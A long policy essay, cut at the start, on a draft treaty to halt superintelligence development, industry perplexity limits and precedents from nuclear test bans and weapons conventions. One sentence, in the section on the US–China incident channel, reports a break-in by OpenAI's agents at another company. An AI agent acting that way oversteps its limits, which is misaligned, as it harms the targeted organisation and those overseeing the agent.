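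A coalition could still learn from the rule, because the owner of a data centre has to know who is renting its chips in order to apply for such a licence or avoid needing one, and a treaty would require the same information about every large customer. But the rule also gives China a reason to become self-sufficient. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they may buy under licence, while they tried to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, a coalition will have little influence over Chinese developers unless China joins and allows inspectors into its chip factories.

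### Limits on research

Even complete control of chips would not be enough for long if researchers kept finding ways to need fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years it would have fallen by a factor of 27, and a single H100 could do what 16 can do now. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it wrong in any case.

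Article VIII therefore also restricts research into much more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. The agency would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not improve AI's general abilities.

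The research ban is the hardest part of the draft to verify, and the chip limits depend on it. Inspectors would have to monitor people because they cannot count ideas as they count chips. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a government to plausibly follow. But they admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach to AI without attracting attention.

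It would also face legal problems in the United States. The nearest precedent is nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment someone discovers it, even if that person works outside the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court decided whether this kind of secrecy is compatible with free speech.

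### Two governments with a veto

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the agreement's Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Other countries could join the agreement, but they would have no vote unless the United States and China admitted them to the council.

The most important check on cheating is the challenge inspection, which a country could request if it suspected a secret data centre. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. But that decision has to be unanimous, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The draft also lets the host object to individual inspectors and limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country.

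A refusal would look suspicious, and the other government could respond by preparing to leave. The draft also relies on evidence that neither government can veto, including satellite images, intelligence and reports from whistleblowers. The parties would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. The companion draft is stronger on inspections, because a simple majority of its 15-member council can order one. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on the council but no vetoes. The two leading AI powers might well refuse to join on those terms.

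### Countries outside, and the end of the ban

Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, unless the agency made an exception. The restriction is meant to make joining more attractive. Article XII would also allow a party to respond with cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres if there were credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the party would have to try sanctions and other peaceful measures first.

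The parties would agree in advance not to treat such an attack on themselves as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would not have promised this. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it permits a state to strike first. The threat of attack is also much more credible against a small country than against the United States or China, which are unlikely to bomb each other's data centres because both have nuclear weapons. The agreement would hold between these two only while each thought that a superintelligence would endanger its own side, whoever built it.

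A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before leaving. A government that has already decided to leave might not comply. The paper acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The agreement has no expiry date, but the authors don't intend the ban to be permanent. They suggest lifting the restrictions once research on alignment (how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend) has a record of success over several years and experts agree that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under worldwide supervision. These conditions appear in the authors' commentary, not in the fifteen articles. Under the articles, the council can amend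 the agreement by consensus, so the United States and China could lift the ban together without anyone else's approval, and either could keep it in force by refusing.

### The laws each country would need

Several existing or proposed national laws cover part of what the agreement would require each party to enact.

| Duty in the draft | What national law would have to do | Closest law or bill so far |
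|---|---|---|
| Article IV: stop training above the caps | Ban large runs and make medium ones subject to approval | The American bill's pause at 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Article V: register and gather chip clusters | Make owners report their chips and, if necessary, move them | The British draft's register of computing customers |
| Article VI: control sales of chips and chip-making machines | Require licences for exports and track domestic sales | American export controls |
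| Article IX: stop restricted research | Create or empower an agency and set penalties | The British draft's ban on automated AI research |
| Article X: protect whistleblowers | Forbid retaliation and cancel secrecy clauses that prevent reports | Whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 |

None of these measures is enough as it stands. The American pause begins at ten times the draft's cap. The British register would show what customers use, but it would not require British companies to declare every cluster of more than 16 chips. SB 53 protects staff who report dangers to American authorities, while the draft would have to protect someone who reported a secret American project to an agency that passes everything it learns to Beijing. Congress or Parliament would find that duty very hard to accept.

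Article V could also be expensive. The authors expect the American government to rely on its constitutional power to take private property for public use, which requires fair compensation. The draft leaves ownership with the companies, and most large data centres could stay where they are, so the costs would come mainly from smaller clusters and from chips that lost value because their owners could no longer train with them.

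National laws passed in advance could make some of these duties easier to adopt. A country that already had a register of chips could submit it within days, and one with a regulator for large training runs would have staff to work with the inspectors. But other governments have no way to check a purely national register. The hardest duties, such as admitting a rival's inspectors, make sense only if the rival accepts them too, so a country is unlikely to legislate for them on its own.

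### From a hotline to a limit

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch a six-stage path, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The companion draft advises against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the danger is already clear.

In the first stage of this path, the American and Chinese leaders jointly rule out some uses of AI, including being the first to use it for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries start tracking chips. In the second, they open secure channels between officials, tell each other once a year about their most consequential systems, and give notice before very large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used. The full agreement follows in the fourth. The world spends the fifth stage making superintelligence safe and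 the sixth building it.

The path starts with the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, while the British and American bills start with a domestic ban. It also relies on the two governments exchanging information early, which neither bill would bring about by itself. A law requiring developers to report large training runs to their own government would help, because officials need to know about the runs before they can notify a rival government.

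The two governments have taken some of the early steps. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The American name uses Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the talks are not about whether to build superintelligence in the sense that campaigners mean.

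The incident channel resembles the secure channels proposed for the second stage, but much about it is undecided. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. It isn't obvious, for instance, whether the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at another American company would have triggered an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

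The summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs. But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized".

Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. Those exchanges could one day help inspectors agree on tests. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

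Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reports that he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If only the second statement is accurate, the understanding would allow a drone to pick its own targets during an operation that a general has approved.

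Neither the September arrangements nor the November understanding limits the development of AI. Either country could build a superintelligence and still comply if it reported incidents and left military decisions to people. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A limit measured by perplexity

The governments have avoided limits on development, but on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, suggested that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their plan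 is stricter than any testing law now in force, but it would be an agreement between companies, and it would allow superintelligence once the safeguards were good enough.

Any such limit needs a unit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed one a week earlier, called perplexity (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives an account). It measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on up to the last of N tokens, then

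perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a legal limit would set a minimum score. For example, companies might agree that nobody may train a model that scores below 3 on a given collection of text until certain safeguards exist.

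In a treaty, a limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute, because better algorithms don't weaken it in the same way. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the model's perplexity is the same as before. Perplexity also tends to fall smoothly as training is scaled up, so a developer can roughly estimate a model's final perplexity before training it.

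Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, not for predicting text, so a model can become far better at hacking while its perplexity on ordinary prose stays the same or gets worse. A company that had reached the limit could put all its extra computing power into this kind of training.

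The test would also be unusually easy to cheat on, because developers would want a bad score, whereas companies normally cheat to get a good one. A developer could adjust a finished model so that it predicted the test passages badly but still wrote excellent code. Inspectors could make this harder by keeping the passages secret and testing earlier copies of the model, but they would have to trust the developer to hand over genuine earlier copies.

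Negotiators would have to settle seemingly minor details that matter, including how to score models and which text to test them on. Models divide text into tokens differently, so scores calculated per token aren't comparable. If one model uses 100 tokens for a passage and scores 16, another that gives the passage the same probability but uses 200 tokens scores 4. Measuring per character would solve this. The choice of text is more political. A model trained mainly on Chinese may predict English novels poorly and still be very capable, and each government would prefer a collection that left its own developers more room.

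The main problem with a perplexity limit is that inspectors can't measure the perplexity of a model they don't know about. They can start looking from a chip register, and satellites can reveal a data centre by its power line, but a perplexity limit depends on access to the model itself. It would therefore work best alongside chip controls. Article XIII of Scher and colleagues' draft already lets the agency test models from the monitored band and use the results to revise the compute limits. If perplexity in that band kept falling while compute stayed the same, the agency would have evidence that algorithms were still improving and that it needed to lower the cap.

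## Nuclear tests: partial ban, threshold, comprehensive ban

Governments first paused nuclear testing in 1958 and finished negotiating a treaty against all nuclear explosions in 1996. Between those dates, they banned tests in the open air and limited the size of underground tests, and the United States passed a law that halted its tests and set a date for a full ban. The 1996 treaty has never entered into force, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since it opened for signature.

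| Step | What it forbade | Whose approval it needed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | In force since October 1963 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | The United States and the Soviet Union | Observed from 1976, ratified in 1990 |
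| Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment, 1992 | American tests for nine months, and again after September 1996 | Congress and the president | Lapsed when India tested in 1998 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | 44 named states | Not in force |

### Why the first treaty left out underground tests

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear bombs in the open air. Radioactive strontium from the fallout turned up in milk and in children's teeth, and protests spread. In late 1958 the three governments stopped testing while they negotiated a full ban, but each had only made its own promise to stop. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* recounts that the pause ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests in the atmosphere. The United States followed within weeks. According to van der Vink, who directed a study of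 test monitoring for Congress, testing peaked immediately before and after the pause.

The talks on a full ban failed over inspections. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and Western scientists monitoring from abroad could not always tell the two apart. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders thought the visits would be used for spying. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and Nikita Khrushchev was offering three.

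The Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided this dispute by banning only tests that other countries could detect without inspectors. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect outside the testing country's borders. President Kennedy also had to win over American military leaders, so he promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests.

States had carried out roughly 550 tests by the end of 1962, most of them in the atmosphere, and have carried out about 1,500 since, nearly all underground. France and China stayed outside the treaty and exploded more than 60 devices in the atmosphere after 1963, the last in China in 1980. The United States counts 1,054 tests. Of these, 928 took place in Nevada, only 100 of them in the atmosphere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

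### Where 150 kilotons came from

The 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which was about 13. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the limit to a summit in Moscow, where Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had failed to agree on missiles and wanted something else to sign. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, but Nixon proposed 100. Overnight, word came from Washington that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150, and Henry Kissinger raised the offer before the Soviets had replied.

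Seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits, so verification does not explain why the Americans chose 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine think they most likely chose it because it would barely disturb their weapons programme. The limit also took effect only in 1976, which left almost two years to test the larger warheads that both sides wanted. As with the test limit, officials could set a compute threshold high enough to spare the work they care about.

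The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports that supporters of arms control thought the threshold treaty's limit was much too high, while sceptics feared that the treaty would preserve a Soviet lead in large warheads and that nobody could verify compliance.

### What seismic stations could detect

Explosions and earthquakes produce waves that look different on a seismograph, because an explosion pushes outward equally in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for Congress, found that stations outside the Soviet Union could detect an ordinary test of less than 1 kiloton anywhere in the country. Instruments in Norway had clearly recorded a test of 0.25 kilotons from 3,800 kilometres away.

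Deliberate concealment was harder to rule out. If a bomb goes off in a large underground cavity, its signal can be up to 70 times weaker, and a mine blast at the same moment might disguise what remains. The office concluded that outsiders could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence. Most experts thought that stations inside the Soviet Union, with strict rules on where and how to test, could lower that threshold to about 5 kilotons. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, nobody had shown that they could identify a hidden test.

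A seismic network therefore cannot fully verify a comprehensive ban. The office thought a government could still reasonably accept one if the benefits outweighed anything a rival might gain from very small secret tests, though some opponents considered the lack of full verification reason enough to reject it. The office also described a gradual approach, which the two countries never tried. They would start with a limit of 10 kilotons, install a network designed for 1 or 2 kilotons, and lower the limit as they gained experience.

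### Why tests near the limit looked like cheating

To enforce a threshold, an analyst has to estimate an explosion's size as well as detect it. Seismologists used a formula of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield) + site correction

The magnitude comes from the height of the seismic waves, and the yield is in kilotons. Analysts obtained *a* and *b* from explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid, so the same bomb produces larger waves there, and the site correction allows for this.

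The real American constants were secret, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose *b* is 0.75 and the proper correction is 0.3. An analyst who leaves out the correction overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a lawful Soviet test of 100 kilotons looks like 250. With half the correction, it looks like about 160, still a violation. The US Air Force's scientific reviewers did something similar in 1977. They accepted that Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested because they did not want to underestimate any test.

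Even with the right correction, the estimates varied. American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and an equal chance of appearing to exceed 600.

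Between 1981 and 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that about as many American tests did too when analysts measured them the same way. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attributed the accusations to a failure to allow for geology.

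President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the yield. In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its tests. CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. For the Soviet explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site result. Seismic estimates had been accurate enough to verify the treaty. Both countries ratified it in 1990, with new verification rules. In the preceding 14 years, the United States had carried out about 220 tests and the Soviet Union about 278.

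### Whether the smaller bans delayed a full one

The 1963 treaty may have delayed a full ban by removing the fallout that people had been protesting against. The timing fits, since the protest movement shrank after 1963 and underground testing went on for three more decades. So does what happened in Kazakhstan in 1989, when underground tests leaked radioactive material and a mass movement formed and forced the Soviet government to stop using the site.

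The partial ban probably relieved the public pressure, but the case that it prevented an early full ban is weak. The three governments had failed to agree on inspections when that pressure was at its strongest, and American military leaders accepted the treaty on the understanding that underground tests would continue. The likely alternative in 1963 was more testing in the atmosphere. Experiments are a better guide than this one episode to whether partial measures weaken support for a full ban.

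The evidence against the threshold treaty is stronger, because some of the people involved admitted to using it for delay. President Carter had withdrawn it from the Senate to pursue a full ban, partly because he feared that opponents would attach crippling conditions. The Reagan and Bush administrations instead insisted on settling how to verify the threshold before discussing anything stricter. The CORRTEX verification technique suited a strategy of delay, because it needs advance notice of a test and so could not detect secret tests under a full ban. A former Pentagon official explained that time spent on such techniques made it easier "to stave off demands for the more constraining comprehensive test ban". The unfinished threshold treaty gave both administrations a respectable excuse, though they opposed a full ban anyway and might have found another.

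### The Soviet halts

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Reagan refused, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. The pause hardly reduced the number of explosions. From 1984 to 1987, the Soviet Union carried out 61 and the United States 62. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) says the pause did change Western public opinion. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, opposed testing and took part in some of the later decisions.

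After the Kazakh protests, the Soviet military moved its tests to the Arctic, where it managed only one more, in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev announced another halt. Boris Yeltsin continued it, and France joined in April 1992. By the autumn of 1992, the United States had carried out more than a dozen tests since the last Soviet one. Members of Congress could ask why their country was still testing when its main rival had stopped.

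### The Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment

Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat who had joined protests in Nevada, led the effort in the House. On 4 June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt to nuclear tests, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1992 Scorecard Vote* (1992). In the Senate the sponsors were Mark Hatfield, a Republican who had seen Hiroshima a month after the bombing; George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader; and James Exon, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) describes Exon as a hawk whom the campaign recruited to broaden its support.

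They attached their amendment to the annual bill that funded energy and water projects. President George H. W. Bush could not veto one section alone, and vetoing the whole bill would also have stopped money for the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator he supported. In Bush (1992), *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, he welcomed the money for the collider, called the testing section "highly objectionable" and promised to seek new legislation, but he lost the election a month later.

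Section 507 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) cut off money for any test that did not meet its conditions:

1. There could be no tests before 1 July 1993.
2. After that, the president had to report to Congress each year on any planned tests and wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to block them.
3. The United States could carry out at most 5 tests in each reporting period and 15 in total. Most had to be of weapons with newly added safety features, such as explosives that resist accidental detonation. Within those totals, each period could include one test of a weapon's reliability, if the president certified that it was vital, and one British test.
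4. The annual report had to include a plan for a multilateral ban on all tests by 30 September 1996.
5. After that date the United States could not test at all unless another country did.

The amendment allowed the 15 tests in response to the best argument against it. Senator Bennett Johnston had told the U.S. Senate about 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons and said that most of the stockpile lacked modern safety features, and that designers could not add them without testing. The exception was so narrow that it was hard to use. The weapons laboratories proposed only one new safety feature, a less sensitive explosive for submarine missiles, and the Navy rejected it because it would make the warheads heavier and shorten the missiles' range.

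The final condition is a trigger clause in reverse, since another country's action would end the ban rather than start it. Hatfield's version of 3 August had no such exception. The exception reassured senators who feared that the United States would be the only country to stop testing, but, as Bush complained, it made American policy depend on foreign governments. India's tests in May 1998 lifted the prohibition under the terms of the law. Since then, the United States has refrained from testing as a matter of presidential policy.

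### From a national law to a treaty

The law forced Bill Clinton to decide on testing within months of taking office. Thomas Graham, then a senior arms control official, recalls in *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) that in February 1993 the White House was considering a treaty that would allow tests of up to 1 kiloton. He also recalls that nobody in the government wanted to extend the halt. The laboratories asked for all 15 tests the law allowed.

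The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, was not convinced and invited outside experts, including von Hippel, to question the plans. As von Hippel remembers it, one laboratory director then offered to accept a halt in return for as much money as testing had brought in. The government later gave the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year, part of which paid for lasers and computers that simulate explosions. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with O'Leary, but Clinton extended the halt in July 1993. China tested three months later, but the United States did not resume testing.

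The law also had some effect abroad. Yeltsin had quietly ordered preparations for two to four tests in case the halts ended. Shortly after Bush signed the act, Russia's defence minister said Russia would not test before mid-1993, when the American halt was due to expire. Negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. The chief American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, told an oral history project, ADST (2016), that because the United States had already stopped testing, the pressure fell on France and China. Both carried out a last series of tests and then signed. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the date in the American law.

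Other causes mattered at least as much. The Cold War had ended, and Russia had stopped testing before Congress acted. In 1995 the nuclear powers also needed other countries to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and those countries wanted disarmament in return. Laboratories with decades of test data could use simulations, so they lost less under a ban. The amendment added a timetable and meant that testing would stop by default if the president did nothing. Congress could do this because the country's main rival had already stopped testing, whereas neither the United States nor China has paused AI development.

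The five recognised nuclear powers spent much of the negotiation over the comprehensive ban deciding what it would still allow. The United States wanted to permit explosions equal to four or five pounds of TNT, Russia up to 10 tons, and France at one point 200 tons. The final text, printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small. It does not ban the weapons themselves, simulations, or experiments that release no nuclear energy.

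### The list of 44 states

India blocked the treaty at the Geneva conference, which required consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it on 10 September 1996. There was no similar way around the treaty's clause on entry into force.

Ledogar explains how that clause became so demanding. The Chemical Weapons Convention, finished four years earlier, could take effect once any 65 states had ratified it. A test ban without the countries that could build bombs would have been a farce, but Canada, Australia and others did not want to reward India, Pakistan and Israel for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty by naming them as essential. The negotiators therefore used a neutral description: states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear reactors. This produced a list of 44. Some wanted to let the treaty take effect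 with one or two of them missing. Russia, Britain and a few others refused, arguing that governments would then press each other to go ahead without the holdouts instead of pressing the holdouts to join.

Thirty years later, the test ban treaty's strict rule for entry into force has not worked as its supporters hoped. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, including 35 of the 44 required for the treaty to take effect. Of the nine states whose ratifications are missing, the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The other missing ratification is Russia's.

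The United States came closest to ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, when the Senate voted 48 to 51 on it, far short of the two-thirds needed. Opponents doubted that the laboratories could keep old warheads reliable without tests, or that anyone could detect small violations. Political tactics also contributed to the defeat, as Senator Jon Kyl had secretly collected promises to vote against the treaty and the Republican leadership allowed little time for debate.

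Von Hippel thinks the other holdouts would probably ratify if the United States did. Ledogar was less hopeful, because China was waiting for India, and neither India nor Pakistan would move first. Russia had helped write the rule that all 44 must ratify, but in November 2023 it joined the holdouts by withdrawing its ratification, saying it was matching the American position. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken called the withdrawal "a significant step in the wrong direction", according to Arab News' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

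If the comprehensive test ban took effect under the same kind of rule as the chemical weapons treaty, it would have bound Russia, Britain and France more than 20 years ago, and Russia would have had to give formal notice to leave. It still would not have bound the United States, China or India. An AI treaty could require far fewer named states to ratify before it takes effect, because few states can train the most advanced models.

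### Threats to resume testing

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Defense Department to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department, not the military, tests warheads, and that Trump might have meant missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify which he meant.

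If Trump did order an explosive nuclear test, Congress would not have to repeal the 1992 ban, because India's tests have already lifted it. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up with American knowledge. China has carried out about 45 tests, and the United States more than 1,000.

Russia also threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which they deny. In August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any new test could set off "reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). No nuclear power had openly resumed testing by then.

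The accusations are difficult to settle because seismic stations may miss very small explosions. The treaty's preparatory commission already runs a worldwide monitoring network, which detected all six North Korean tests. Once the treaty is in force, any 30 of the 51 members of its executive council could send inspectors to a suspected site. Until then, the commission has no power to inspect sites.

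## Biological and chemical weapons: from a ban on use to a ban on development

In 1925, governments agreed not to use chemical or biological weapons in war, but could still make them. A 1972 treaty banned the development and possession of biological weapons, and a 1993 treaty did the same for chemical weapons. These two treaties are the closest precedent for a ban on developing superintelligence, because they ban making weapons whose ingredients also have peaceful uses.

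| | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Use in war | Development, production, possession and transfer | Development, production, possession, transfer and use |
| Took effect | 1928 | 1975 | 1997 |
| Routine inspections | None | None | Military sites and chemical plants |
| Where a state takes an accusation | No procedure | UN Security Council, where five states have a veto | The treaty's own organisation |
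| Destruction of stocks | Not required | Required, without inspectors | Required, with inspectors present |

### A ban on use that allowed retaliation

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and Britain raised the subject at the League of Nations in 1920. The League's military advisers thought that peacetime limits on production would not prevent use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). René Viviani, a French delegate, argued that governments could not stop the use of gas without stopping its manufacture, and that this would be harder than stopping the manufacture of guns.

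At a conference in Washington in 1922, five naval powers agreed to ban chemical warfare. France refused to ratify the treaty because it also restricted submarines, so the ban never took effect. The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but did not restrict submarines or weapons production. According to the United Nations, the original proposal covered only gas, and the negotiators added biological weapons at Poland's suggestion.

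The parties to the Protocol made promises only to one another, so they had no obligations toward colonies, rebel groups or states that had not joined. If one side in a war used gas, the other could reply with gas. Many governments spelled this out in reservations. The American nonprofit NTI describes the Protocol as a no-first-use agreement. It also let states build the stockpiles they would need to retaliate.

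Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although all four countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Zanders still credits the Protocol with making the weapons disreputable, which prepared the way for the later bans, and with giving the UN a legal basis to investigate alleged attacks. The main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, but fear of retaliation probably explains that at least as well as the Protocol does.

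### Why the United States gave up biological weapons first

In Nixon (1969), *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, the president renounced all biological weapons that kill or incapacitate. He confined the American programme to defensive research, asked the Defense Department how to dispose of existing stocks, and backed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then. The renunciation did not depend on the Soviet Union doing anything in return.

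A secret staff summary for the National Security Council, written a month earlier, suggests that officials thought they were giving up very little. Biological agents spread unpredictably and decay in storage. A small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but a president who wanted to kill on that scale already had nuclear weapons. Retaliation in kind would probably come too late to achieve any military objective. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep only defensive research.

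The United States also had something to gain, because biological agents were cheap and virtually any industrial country could make them. A country with a large nuclear arsenal was better off if nobody had them. The decision also answered critics at home. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes growing public criticism during the Vietnam War. The biologist Matthew Meselson had given Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness.

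Officials judged chemical weapons differently. Nerve gas acts quickly enough to matter in a battle, and the Soviet Union was better prepared than the United States to use it in Europe. If American troops could retaliate with gas, Soviet troops would also have to fight in masks and protective clothing. Nixon therefore promised only that the United States would not use chemical weapons first, and the country kept a stock of about 30,000 tons.

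The United States gave up a weapon unilaterally because it thought the weapon was nearly useless to it. A president who sees superintelligence as a race to win, as Trump does, has no comparable reason to give it up first.

### Why the 1972 treaty left out chemical weapons

The Soviet Union had long insisted on a single treaty for biological and chemical weapons. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, and Nixon's officials also came to treat the two separately. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) required them to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare".

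Negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical ones made a treaty possible. Armies still wanted chemical weapons, and a ban on those would have required inspections throughout a large civilian industry. Biological weapons seemed so impractical that many governments would accept a ban without inspections. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate on biological weapons separately, as Britain had proposed. Hansard's *Treaty on Chemical and Biological Warfare* records a British minister welcoming the change.

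American and Soviet negotiators then removed much of the British draft. *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* (Sims, 2001) reports that they cut the explicit ban on use, every mention of research, and the UN secretary-general's role in investigating some alleged breaches. Sims blames haste, saying that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to clear the way for an agreement on nuclear missiles. When the two governments presented identical drafts in August 1971, no other Western state would co-sponsor the American one until it was improved.

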